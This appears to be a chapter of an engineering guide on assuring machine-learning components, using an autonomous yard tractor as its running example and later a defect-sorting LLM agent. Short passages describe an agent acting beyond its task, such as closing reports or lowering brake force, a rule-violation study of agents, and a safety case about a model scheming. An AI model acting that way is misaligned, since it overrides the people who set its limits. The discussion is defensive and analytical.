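| Period | Share in night rain | Overall miss rate | Requirement of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
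| Whole year | 5% | 0.6% | Met |
| Winter | 20% | 2.1% | Not met |
| One night shift with constant rain | 100% | 10% | Not met |

The model is identical in all three rows. It meets the requirement only when night rain makes up less than about 9.1 percent of encounters.

With more conditions, the overall miss rate is still an average of the rates for each condition, weighted by that condition's share of encounters, so it cannot exceed the highest one. A detector that misses at most 1 percent in every condition therefore meets the requirement under any mix of conditions. If its miss rate exceeds 1 percent in even one condition, it will fail the requirement under some mix, so the integrator should set the limit for each condition separately.

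The tractor's target is an average over a million hours, so an integrator could argue that a bad rate in night rain is tolerable if night rain is rare. This holds only while night rain accounts for less than 9.1 percent of encounters, so someone has to count those encounters and park the tractor when there are too many. Even then, the people who work the wet night shifts carry nearly all the risk.

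Requiring each channel to meet its limit in every condition also removes one cause of joint failure. In the earlier weather example, the camera and the lidar stop each met their limit on average but not in heavy rain or fog. If both channels miss at most 1 person in 100 in every condition, and fail independently within each condition, the tractor misses at most 1 person in 10,000 in any weather.

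Covering each condition separately requires more testing. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light and five postures make 60 conditions, which would need about 18,000 clean encounters at 299 each. The integrator has to merge some conditions, and needs evidence that the detector behaves similarly across those it merges.

Engineers can't rely on intuition to tell which conditions matter. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested detectors trained on clear daytime images. Their ability to locate pedestrians typically fell by less than 15 percent in fog and snow, more in rain, and most at night. Performance fell more for buses than for pedestrians, so results for one type of object don't apply to another.

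Published robustness scores may not help much either. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that researchers usually report average precision, which doesn't give the miss rate at the threshold in use. Real test images of bad weather are also scarce. One fog dataset contains only 101 images. Even if a detector found the person in 101 independent encounters, that would only support the claim that its miss rate is at most about 3 percent. The paper investigates choosing a separate threshold for each kind of weather. On the tractor, this could limit the extra needless stops to night rain.

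### CUBICS: a guarantee for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, apply the same principle to data from operation. They divide the operating domain into situations, such as rain with high wind at night. The component's contract then has two parts, an estimate of how often each situation occurs and a separate guarantee for each one. If the component has succeeded r times and failed s times in a situation, and engineers know nothing else about it, the estimated probability of success and the uncertainty are

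estimate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Engineers can update both figures while the component runs in shadow mode, where its outputs control nothing. They can then weight the guarantees by how often each situation occurs to get an overall figure. The individual guarantees are more useful to an integrator, who could have the tractor check the rain sensor and the clock, look up the guarantee for the current situation, and slow down or stop if that guarantee is too weak.

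In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 trials, the estimates converged on the failure rates that the researchers had built in. They then trained a current object detector on a large public set of driving images and counted how many of the people in the validation images it found:

| Situation | People in the images | People found | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
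| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

These rates count people in single images, so they aren't comparable with the tractor's misses per encounter. But they show that a pooled figure with almost no uncertainty can hide a serious weakness. Herd and colleagues list fog at dawn or dusk among the situations where recall looks adequate but there is too little data. The data suggest that recall there is worse than that, because their formula gives it a 95 percent probability of lying between about 10 and 44 percent, well below the clear-day figure. The main reason for caution is that the 22 people may come from only a few images.

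The overall figure matters less. Its expected value is 65.3 percent, the same as the pooled figure's, because both use the same data and the same mix of situations. Its uncertainty is 21 times higher, which corresponds to a margin of about 3 percentage points either way, compared with 0.6 for the pooled figure.

The method depends on knowing which situation the component was in. Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to rarer situations, which made the estimates there too optimistic. They conclude that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and don't create false confidence. This seems to understate the problem for rare situations. If 1 percent of the clear-day results were assigned to fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated recall there would double to 51 percent and the uncertainty would fall by nearly two-thirds.

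When the situation is unclear, CUBICS splits each result. If a sensor gives an 80 percent probability of dry weather and 20 percent of night rain, a miss counts as 0.8 of a failure in the dry and 0.2 in the rain. For the detector in the tractor example, which misses people 100 times as often in night rain, this is the wrong way round. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the miss happened in the rain is

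(0.2 × 0.10) / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.001) = 96%

The split therefore makes the detector look better in rain than it is. The published experiments hardly test this step, because the situation was always known in the simulation and the image dataset came with weather labels.

Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that realistic domains have too many situations to cover with data, that old results keep the same weight even if the component's performance has since changed, and that the method treats missing a nearby person the same as missing a distant, half-hidden one. A further problem is that shadow mode on the tractor needs some way to notice when the detector misses a person. If the lidar provides that check, the record will omit the encounters in which both channels failed.

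### Outside the domain, and with damaged sensors

If the operating domain excludes thick fog, the test should measure whether the tractor stops before the fog gets too thick, not whether the detector can find people in it. Testers should include both fog that thickens over an hour and a tractor driving out of a clear shed into a fog bank, because a monitor that handles one may be too slow for the other. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs, discussed earlier, may catch some exits from the operating domain that nobody listed.

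Engineers need to test the detector and the image check together for sensor damage. Suppose the tractor's detector exceeds its permitted miss rate once dirt covers 5 percent of the lens, while the image check raises an alarm at 10 percent. Each may pass its own test, but with dirt on 5 to 10 percent of the lens, the tractor drives with an inadequate detector and no warning. The team should increase the dirt in small steps and record when the detector exceeds its permitted miss rate and when the alarm starts. The same method works for a misaligned camera, lost frames or an overheated computer. If overheating delays the output by 0.3 seconds, a tractor moving at 3 metres per second travels another 0.9 metres before it brakes, even though every detection is still correct.

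Testers should also combine faults with difficult conditions inside the domain. For example, a slightly dirty lens may be acceptable on a dry afternoon but not in night rain with headlights shining into it.

### Deliberate attack

Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail, either by editing the digital image or by changing a physical object in front of the camera. A low average miss rate does not protect against them, because an attacker can choose the time and place. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports that a physical attack on pedestrian detectors was most effective in poor visibility, so engineers should test attacks in the worst conditions in which the detector is allowed to operate, as well as in good light.

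The success rate from such a test depends on the attacker's skill, and a real attacker can study the defences and try something else, so the rate is not a probability of failure in service. The test report should include how much the team knew about the model, what access it had and how long it tried.

The division of the defences follows from what each company controls. The supplier should:

- protect the training data and the model from tampering
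- include altered examples in training
- have an independent team attack each release, and tell the integrator what succeeded
- sign the files it delivers, so that others can detect changes

The integrator should check those signatures before installation, restrict access to the tractor's network and update system, and compare the camera's readings with those of a sensor that works on a different principle. The operator controls who can get close to the machine.

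The lidar stop is useful here because it doesn't depend on an object's appearance in a camera image. But if an attack disables the camera's detection, the lidar stop is the only safeguard, and it may miss 1 person in 100. If the integrator allows attacks to account for a tenth of the permitted miss rate of 1 in 10,000, they must affect no more than 1 encounter in 1,000. Nobody can measure how often attacks will happen in advance, as they can with rain, so the integrator has to justify that limit by showing how hard an attack would be.

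### What a proof about a neural network covers

A failed attack may only mean that the attacker didn't search well enough. Formal verification can prove that no input in a limited set makes the network break a stated property. For an image classifier, the property is often the formal robustness condition described earlier, that the label stays the same for every image close enough to an original.

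Many networks consist largely of units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. A very small network shows how a proof works. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is

max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The aim is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term can reach 1, so adding their limits gives a bound of 2, which is too high to prove this. The tool then splits the range at zero. In each half, one term is always zero, so the output is at most 1 and the property holds for every input in the range.

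Every unit may require such a split, so n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this exponential growth as the obstacle to proofs about larger networks. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that delays splits until they are needed. This method could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could.

Its test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The prototype has 45 networks of 300 units each. Each network uses five numbers about the aircraft's state to choose one of five turn advisories. Because there are only five inputs, a proof can cover a whole range of flight situations, not just inputs close to one example. Researchers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. The original checks took between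 seconds and days, and some never finished.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now completed all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample shows that the network breaks the stated property, but not necessarily that two aircraft would collide.

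The table gives a selection of the competition's other tasks, with the results of the overall winner.

| Task | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state within set limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | Label stays the same when the camera moves very slightly | 93 | 6 | 1 |
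| Road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Label stays the same under small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photograph classifier | 138 million | Label stays the same when between one and all of the pixels change slightly | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard it is to verify. The winning tool solved every task for the largest network but proved nothing about road-sign networks with about a hundredth as many parameters.

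### From a proved region to a safe machine

In the indoor recognition task, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. Covering one metre of straight movement in such steps would take 50,000 proofs, for one scene in one light. The camera on a working tractor shakes by much more than a hundredth of a millimetre. The competition also includes an object detector, which is closer to what the tractor uses, but it is a much reduced version that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. For each image, the tools had to show only that at least one box would still identify the same object. The winning tool did this in 66 of 72 cases.

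A proof that the output stays the same is useful only if the original output is right. If the detector misses a crouching worker, a tool may be able to prove that it also misses the worker in every similar image. Rain changes an image by much more than these regions allow. A correct detection also does not protect the worker if the brakes respond too late.

Accuracy falls as the region gets larger. In one set of experiments in the competition report, a classifier trained to resist pixel changes of 2 parts in 255 labelled 84 percent of test images correctly, and a tool could prove that 66 percent would be labelled correctly under any change of that size or smaller. When the permitted change was four times as large, a network of the same type labelled 57 percent correctly, with proofs for 35 percent. A supplier that trains a detector to resist stronger attacks may therefore make it worse at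 finding people in ordinary conditions.

The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded a wrong answer or a missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner. On one set of 200 tasks, one tool reported proofs for all of them, while the winner proved 123. That set could hardly expose a false proof, because its organisers had removed most tasks with known counterexamples. Rounding can also change results very close to a limit, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while the machine's computer rounds numbers. An integrator who relies on a proof should ask which tool produced it, whether a second tool gives the same result, and whether it applies to the network as installed.

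Proofs are most useful for components with few inputs. If the tractor had a small network that set the braking force from distance, speed and load, the integrator could ask for a proof that a shorter distance never leads to weaker braking anywhere in the permitted range.

### What EASA's MLEAP project found

MLEAP was a two-year research project to find practical ways of meeting EASA's learning assurance objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. EASA uses the findings in its rulemaking and in its work on the joint aviation standard with SAE International and EUROCAE, but the conclusions are the consortium's own. Numalis sells a formal verification tool, so it has a commercial interest in one of the methods.

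In the *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tried methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in images of aircraft, and avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu). They identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate even some of these factors, and all needed expert interpretation. Estimating completeness and representativeness objectively would require knowing the true range and frequency of whatever the data should represent. The two aims also conflict, because developers have to over-represent rare cases for the model to learn them.

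To assess generalisation, the consortium tested mathematical bounds on how much worse a model may do on new data than on the data used to develop it. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones, and some common measures even pointed in the wrong direction. Such bounds usually assume that the new data come from the same source as the old, so even precise bounds would not have predicted the tractor's winter failure. Galibert and colleagues also warn that an accuracy of 95 percent does not show how the 5 percent of errors are distributed.

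The consortium compared three groups of methods for assessing robustness. Statistical tests are the easiest to apply but can sample only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Formal methods give stronger results, but mostly for small regions of the input space, and they have trouble with large networks. Field trials and expert judgement are practical but give less confidence, so they may suit less critical uses. The consortium recommends combining the three groups.

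The project's terms can cause confusion in a contract. According to the consortium, EASA uses "stability" for performance on regular inputs and "robustness" for performance on adverse ones, while ISO/IEC standards tend to call both robustness. A supplier can therefore call its detector robust after testing it only in ordinary weather. The integrator should leave the word out of the requirement and specify the condition, the permitted miss rate and how the tractor should respond when the detector can't meet that rate.

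## Accepting a general-purpose model as a component

The supplier of the yard tractor's person detector can test it on the one task it performs. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no single task. Companies usually build such a model into their systems by sending requests over a network to computers that its developer controls. Some also connect the model to tools, so that it can search files or send commands in several steps without waiting for a person. Engineers call this combination an agent.

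In the yard tractor illustration, suppose the integrator wants to add an agent to its fleet software. The agent reads defect reports typed by yard staff and decides when each tractor goes to the workshop. Someone reports that a tractor "rolls a bit before it holds". Its brakes are wearing out, but the agent classes the defect as minor, like scratched paint, and the tractor goes back to work.

### What the supplier's documents leave out

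The integrator would want the same evidence it requested from the detector's supplier, but most of it doesn't exist or isn't available. Developers usually describe their training data only in general terms. The model has no stated operating domain, because it accepts almost any text. The developer hasn't measured the model's error rate on defect reports, and an error rate measured on other kinds of text wouldn't apply to them.

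The developer can also change or withdraw the model. When METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, revised its tests in January 2026, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). If a model is withdrawn, the integrator can't repeat the acceptance test or rerun the model to investigate an accident.

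The main document that comes with a new model is usually a system card, in which the developer reports tests of the model's abilities, dangers and safeguards. Suppliers of conventional safety-related components provide a safety manual under IEC 61508. The two documents typically differ as follows:

| What the integrator needs to know | Safety manual | System card |
|---|---|---|
| What the component will do | A specified function within stated limits | Test scores, with no commitment for a particular use |
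| What the integrator must ensure | Assumptions of use | General advice and prohibited uses |
| How the component fails | Failure modes, often with rates | Failures found in the developer's chosen tests |
| Which product the evidence covers | An identified configuration | A named model, tested with the developer's own settings and tools |

A system card can help an integrator choose which models to try, but it gives little evidence about defect reports.

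Research on whole systems doesn't fill the gap either. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which 57 percent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 percent the full system. They screened 4,259 documents for audits of how AI systems work with their surroundings and kept 58. About two-thirds of those proposed a method rather than applying an existing one. Their searches ended in November 2024, so they missed most work on current agents. They also point out that integrators may have to answer for failures of models they barely control, which fits the legal duties described earlier.

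### A safety case that did not transfer

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worked through this problem for a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people. Its chief executive wants an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The researchers chose that model because Google DeepMind had published a safety case for it, arguing that it couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (secretly working against its developer's intentions). They tried to use DeepMind's safety case as a component safety case, meaning an argument about one part that an integrator can build into the case for the whole system.

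The claim didn't fit RobotCorp's planned use, because it covered use inside Google and relied on safeguards there that customers don't receive with the model. Reviewers had also taken "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limits were $10 million in losses and a very low risk of injury. Google DeepMind's researchers and the reviewers had raised objections that were still unresolved. The RobotCorp team narrowed its plan from general use across the company to a coding agent for product developers, and had to start building its own safety case.

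The exercise lasted 12 weeks, and its small team had no real product to test. Barrett had also led the earlier critical review of Google DeepMind's case. But the first two mismatches don't depend on the exercise or on the quality of Google's evidence. Even a flawless argument about Google's offices would not cover RobotCorp's factory, just as a good record in a tanker aircraft was little evidence about the 737 MAX.

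Barrett and colleagues propose that developers supply component safety cases with their models. Each safety case would state the assumptions of use and what the integrator must do to meet them. It would also describe known failures and vulnerabilities, with enough reliability data to judge how much they matter. Capability results would apply to an identified configuration, so that an integrator could tell when they no longer applied. The railway standard EN 50129 and ISO 26262 already have similar arrangements for components. For the maintenance agent, an assumption might be that reports are in English, and a known failure might be that the model tends to underrate problems described casually.

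### Whether a supplier can foresee enough

A developer can reply that it can't foresee every use of a model that goes into a vast number of systems. This is a good reason for the developer not to quote a failure rate for defect reports it has never seen.

The developer of a general-purpose model may not know how it will be used, but that is a weak reason to state no assumptions about its use. The maker of a microcontroller may not know whether the chip will end up in a brake or a seat heater. ISO 26262 lets the maker develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". The maker documents its assumptions about how the chip will be used, and the vehicle's engineers check whether they hold. A list of assumptions for a language model would be less complete, because a chip executes the same instructions in either product, whereas a model may respond differently to a small change of wording.

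A model's developer can provide much of what an integrator needs without knowing what the integrator will build. The developer knows which version it is serving, when it plans to withdraw that version and which settings it used in testing. It can measure how often the model gives the same answer when a prompt is repeated. It could also limit its firm claims to a few common uses.

Ideally, a safety claim about a general-purpose model would hold for every use. Barrett and colleagues consider two kinds of claim that would do this. One is that the model is incapable of causing a given harm, and the other is that it is aligned and so won't cause that harm in any use. They expect the first to become untenable for the most capable models, and they know of no published example of the second. Integrators will therefore probably have to produce most of the safety evidence for their own task themselves.

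### Average success and repeated success

This work is needed even when a model's test scores seem high. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model on this measure, a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes at 50 percent success. The post's figures imply a horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80 percent, roughly a tenth as long.

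METR calculates the horizon for a success probability p as

horizon = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures above give a β of about 0.59. At 99 percent, the level the tractor's detector has to meet, the formula gives 19 seconds.

No one should treat an estimated 99 percent horizon as a measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and that the result would depend heavily on the method. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which distorts the whole curve. When METR's analysis counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 9 hours and the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Newer models have longer horizons, and METR calls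 measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. But an integrator can't tell from a longer 50 percent horizon how often a model fails at a task it usually completes.

The average also doesn't show which tasks the model can complete reliably. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The integrator has to find out which group its own task belongs to.

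Running each task several times reveals this. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes the share of all attempts that succeed from the share of tasks on which every attempt succeeds. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) provides figures for an agent that uses Anthropic's Sonnet model, which made five attempts at each of 87 tasks:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts that passed | 19.3% |
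| Tasks passed at least once | 24 (27.6%) |
| Tasks passed all five times | 12 (13.8%) |

The agent therefore succeeded only some of the time on half the tasks it could complete. Scores also tended to drop when the researchers repeated runs that a benchmark had recorded as successes, because some of those successes had been lucky. A supplier's successful demonstration may also be a lucky run.

If every attempt had an independent 19.3 percent chance of passing, the agent would have passed all five attempts on only about 0.03 percent of tasks. The actual share was higher because its successes were concentrated on particular tasks. This is somewhat encouraging for an integrator with a narrow task, since an agent with a poor average may still be dependable at that task.

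Failures can persist across repeated attempts. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each analytical task. In the "divert" category, 11 of the agents had no task that they got completely right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on only 11 percent of tasks. The same failures tended to recur, so taking a majority vote over three runs would probably help little with such tasks. By contrast, whenever GPT-6 Astra solved a task in the "stop" category once, it solved it all three times.

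Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked for a trend across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested agents on web research and customer service, with five runs per task. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all in web research, although accuracy rose. They score consistency as the average over all tasks of

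(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. Success in four runs out of five scores only 0.36, but failure in all five scores 1, so the consistency score is useful only alongside the success rate.

Even the newest models were only modestly consistent, and many gave different results when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Runs varied even with the randomness setting at zero, possibly because of small differences in how the servers did the arithmetic. The models coped well with simulated tool failures, and the newer ones were better at estimating their own chances of success. The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one agent design for each, so it can't establish how an agent would handle defect reports.

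### Actions nobody asked for

A detector can fail only by reporting wrongly, but an agent can also act outside its task. The maintenance agent might close a report that a mechanic opened, or lower a tractor's braking force to reduce wear. The integrator should list such actions as separate hazards, because a test that checks only how the agent sorts reports wouldn't reveal them.

Rabanser and colleagues checked customer-service agents against four rules, one of which prohibited unauthorised changes. The latest models broke the rules least, and serious violations were rare. The researchers combine frequency and severity in one score:

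safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

The most serious violations have a severity of 1 and the least serious 0.25. An agent that commits one of the most serious violations in 1 percent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits one of the least serious in 4 percent. The integrator should therefore ask for serious violations to be reported separately. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason.

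Telling the agent never to change brake settings is a weak safeguard, because it relies on the model to follow the instruction. The fleet software should prevent the agent's account from changing those settings.

### Language models and industrial equipment

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computer systems that control physical equipment such as dams and water treatment works. The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

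The agencies do see uses for language models, typically in business systems that work on data exported from the control network. They want organisations to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, and to decide in advance when to return to conventional automation or manual work. They also advise buyers to demand that vendors:

- disclose the AI in their products and where its models run
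- report signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- say whether the product can work without a constant internet connection
- let the operator switch AI features off

The guidance isn't binding, and its rule on safety decisions is harder to apply than it seems. One of its examples is a fictional AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The guidance lists the risk that the company might replace equipment too early, but not the risk that the AI might miss a failing generator, which could do more harm. Sorting defect reports also affects safety, although it looks like office work, because it determines whether a tractor with worn brakes drives among people in the yard. Under the agencies' rule, the agent almost certainly shouldn't make that decision.

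### Using the model within limits, or refusing it

The integrator can start by narrowing the task. Suppose the agent may mark a report as urgent or take a tractor out of service, but may not postpone a repair or declare a tractor fit. Most of its mistakes would then waste working hours. But mechanics who trust the agent may stop reading the reports it hasn't marked, and the brake report would wait as before. A mechanic must therefore still read every report before the tractor's next shift.

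The integrator also needs a test set for this task. It could collect past reports from several yards, have mechanics label them and withhold the reports from the people who write the agent's instructions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring success over repeated runs and equivalent wordings, and counting the prohibited actions that the agent attempts and the system blocks. It also recommends setting a minimum result for each measure before testing and not combining the measures into one score. As with the detector, a limit of 1 miss in 100 requires 299 trials without a miss, and here each trial must be a different urgent report. Running 60 reports five times each produces 300 results but evidence about only 60 reports.

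The test results apply to one version of the model, together with its instructions, tools and settings. The integrator should keep all of these fixed and treat a change to any of them as a reason to test again. If the supplier offers only "the latest model", the integrator can't know whether the model running in the yard is the one it tested.

An automatic brake test at the start of each shift is a much better independent check than a keyword filter or a second language model, because it measures the stopping distance and doesn't depend on how a report is worded. A filter that searches reports for "brake" would miss "rolls a bit before it holds", and a second model might miss it too. The agent should also have its own account, with permission to read reports and add entries to one queue. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise logging an AI system's actions under an identity separate from those of people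 and other machines, which would let the integrator see who closed a report.

Finally, systems engineers should prepare for losing the service altogether. On 17 April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company whose staff relied on the model for daily work. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude shut down firm without explanation, claims CTO* reports that Anthropic cited policy violations but didn't specify which ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), the employees also lost their integrations and conversation histories, and could appeal only through an online form. Access returned after 15 hours, and the suspension turned out to be a false positive.

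Fifteen hours is 0.17 percent of a year, so an annual availability guarantee of 99.8 percent could permit a whole night in which nobody sorts the yard's reports. The integrator should store the reports and the work queue on its own systems and practice running a shift without the agent. Commentators on the Belo case suggested keeping a second AI supplier ready, but this helps only if the second model has passed the same tests.

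The integrator should refuse the agent if it can't keep the version fixed, if the agent falls short of a minimum required result, or if no independent check can catch an error that might injure someone. The integrator may also not need a language model. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell organisations to consider established technology before AI, and a form with the question "Do the brakes hold at once?" would identify the worn brakes more reliably than any agent reading free text.

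## The assurance case and the decision to accept

By this stage the yard tractor's integrator has a hazard analysis, a supplier's file, several sets of test results and a list of known weaknesses. Someone has to judge whether this evidence justifies letting the tractor drive among people. An assurance case (a safety case is one kind) lets other people check the reasoning before anyone approves the tractor.

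### Building the case

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) build their safety case templates from claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. No test can directly support a claim as vague as "the tractor is adequately safe", so engineers break it down until evidence can support or refute each part. They use five kinds of step:

| Step | Example from the tractor |
|---|---|
| Concretion: make a claim more precise | "Safe" becomes "at most one collision with an undetected person per million hours" |
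| Calculation: derive one value from others | 0.01 encounters per hour × 1 miss in 10,000 = 1 collision per million hours |
| Decomposition: divide a claim into parts | Separate claims for night rain and all other conditions |
| Substitution: replace one object with an equivalent one | Results from the test tractor apply to the tractors on sale |
| Evidence incorporation: attach evidence to a claim | Recorded encounters support a limit on the miss rate |

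Each step needs a side claim to justify it. For example, the substitution is valid only if the test tractor has the same software, sensors and brakes as the others. Engineers often leave side claims out of a summary, so a reviewer should ask for them.

In this illustration, the tractor uses the detector that misses 10 percent of people in night rain and 0.1 percent in all other conditions. The top claim is that the tractor causes at most one collision with an undetected person per million operating hours. The context is one yard with stated routes, speeds and lighting; one identified version of the detector; and one encounter per 100 hours. Night rain is outside the operating domain.

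| Area | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Missing at most 1 person in 10,000 meets the collision limit | Hazard analysis, encounter counts from the yard |
| Component | The detector misses at most 1 person in 100 in each permitted condition | Supplier's development records, 299 new encounters per condition without a miss |
| Architecture | With both safeguards, the tractor misses at most 1 person in 20,000 in permitted conditions | 60,000 staged encounters in which at least one safeguard always worked |
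| Architecture | A rain and light check parks the tractor before at least 98 percent of night-rain encounters | 149 trials without a late stop |
| Operation | The yard stays as described | Light readings, continued encounter counts, the operator's signed duties |

The 60,000 encounters take about 6,000 hours, but they test both safeguards together, so the integrator doesn't have to assume that the camera fails independently of the lidar stop. The component claim is still useful because a test in the yard's usual mix of conditions may include few encounters in the rarer ones.

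The architecture limits leave room for mistakes by the rain check. Suppose the integrator also stages 300 encounters in night rain. The camera misses 30 people and the lidar stop catches all 30, which supports a limit of 1 miss in 100 for the whole tractor in night rain. That is 100 times the permitted rate. In winter, 20 percent of encounters happen in night rain. If the check fails to prevent 2 percent of those, they make up about 0.5 percent of the encounters that remain, and the overall miss rate is at most

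0.005 × 0.01 + 0.995 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.0001

This just meets the limit of 1 in 10,000.

### Joining the supplier's case to the system's case

If the supplier delivers a safety case for the detector, its top claim can become the component claim in the integrator's case. The integrator also has to turn each of the supplier's assumptions of use into a claim and support it, which engineers call discharging the assumption. If the supplier assumes that nobody will use the detector in night rain, the integrator discharges this by parking the tractor in those conditions. For an assumption about lighting, the integrator needs the operator's written commitment and readings that confirm it.

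Reviewers should also read the two cases together. The supplier might accept some misses of crouching workers because the tractor has a lidar stop, while the integrator sets the lidar to ignore low objects because the detector is supposed to find people. Each case looks complete on its own, but neither safeguard protects a crouching worker whom the detector misses.

### Defeaters and confidence

A defeater is a reason why a claim or its evidence might be wrong. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. The tractor's case has to answer at least these four:

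| Defeater | Kind | Answer | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses 10 percent of people in night rain | Rebutting | Exclude night rain and park the tractor automatically | Rain that the check detects too late |
| Staged workers may not move like real ones | Undercutting | Record real movements and stage them in the same proportions | Postures too rare to appear in the recordings |
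| Workers may come to trust the tractor and step in front of it more often | Undercutting | Count encounters and stop operation above a set rate | The delay before the count reveals an increase |
| The rain sensor may fail | Undercutting | Park the tractor when the signal is missing or invalid | A faulty sensor that reports dry weather |

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby made the search for defeaters, reasons that would overturn a claim, central to their method. They want engineers to keep looking for defeaters and to record them, with the answers, in the finished case. They also want arguments to be mainly deductive, so that the claim must be true if everything beneath it is true. "The tractor passed its staged tests, so it will be safe in the yard" does not meet this standard. Adding the claim that the staged encounters represent those in the yard brings it much closer and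 gives a critic something specific to attack. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) requires investigators who uphold a defeater to mark the affected part of the argument as unsupported.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) summarises their alternative, which is to assess the positive support, the negative challenges and the residual doubts separately. The tractor's collision claim, for example, depends on three tested limits, for permitted conditions, night rain and the rain check, each with 95 percent confidence. Confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85 percent. Testing each to 98.3 percent would restore 95 percent overall but make the tests more than a third longer. This calculation also leaves out the doubt about whether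 volunteers move like workers, which is hard to express as a percentage. Bloomfield and colleagues say that calculating confidence across a case is still a research topic, and that engineers often have to judge whether the remaining defeaters matter.

### A structured method for AI systems

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that traditional safety cases depend on stable designs and known failure modes. Developers of generative models often discover what a model can do only after training it. The researchers classify the claims, arguments and evidence that such cases need and provide reusable templates. They also describe four patterns, which cover:

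- capabilities that evaluators discover after training
- comparison with an existing system when there is no reliable correct answer
- updates and redeployment
- decisions based on risk thresholds

The proposal would include software that helps developers build assurance cases, a second tool that assessors use to check them, and a registry of approved versions. The worked example is an AI system for evaluating government tenders.

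The patterns for thresholds and updates suit the tractor well. The comparison pattern is weaker because, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the existing system may never have had formal certification. A tractor that is "no worse than a human driver" could injure as many people as before. The integrator has an explicit collision limit and should use it. For the maintenance agent, which sorts free-text reports, comparison with the mechanics who do the job now may be the only practical option.

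### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had no AI component, but the inquiry into its loss, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is a well-known account of a failed safety case.

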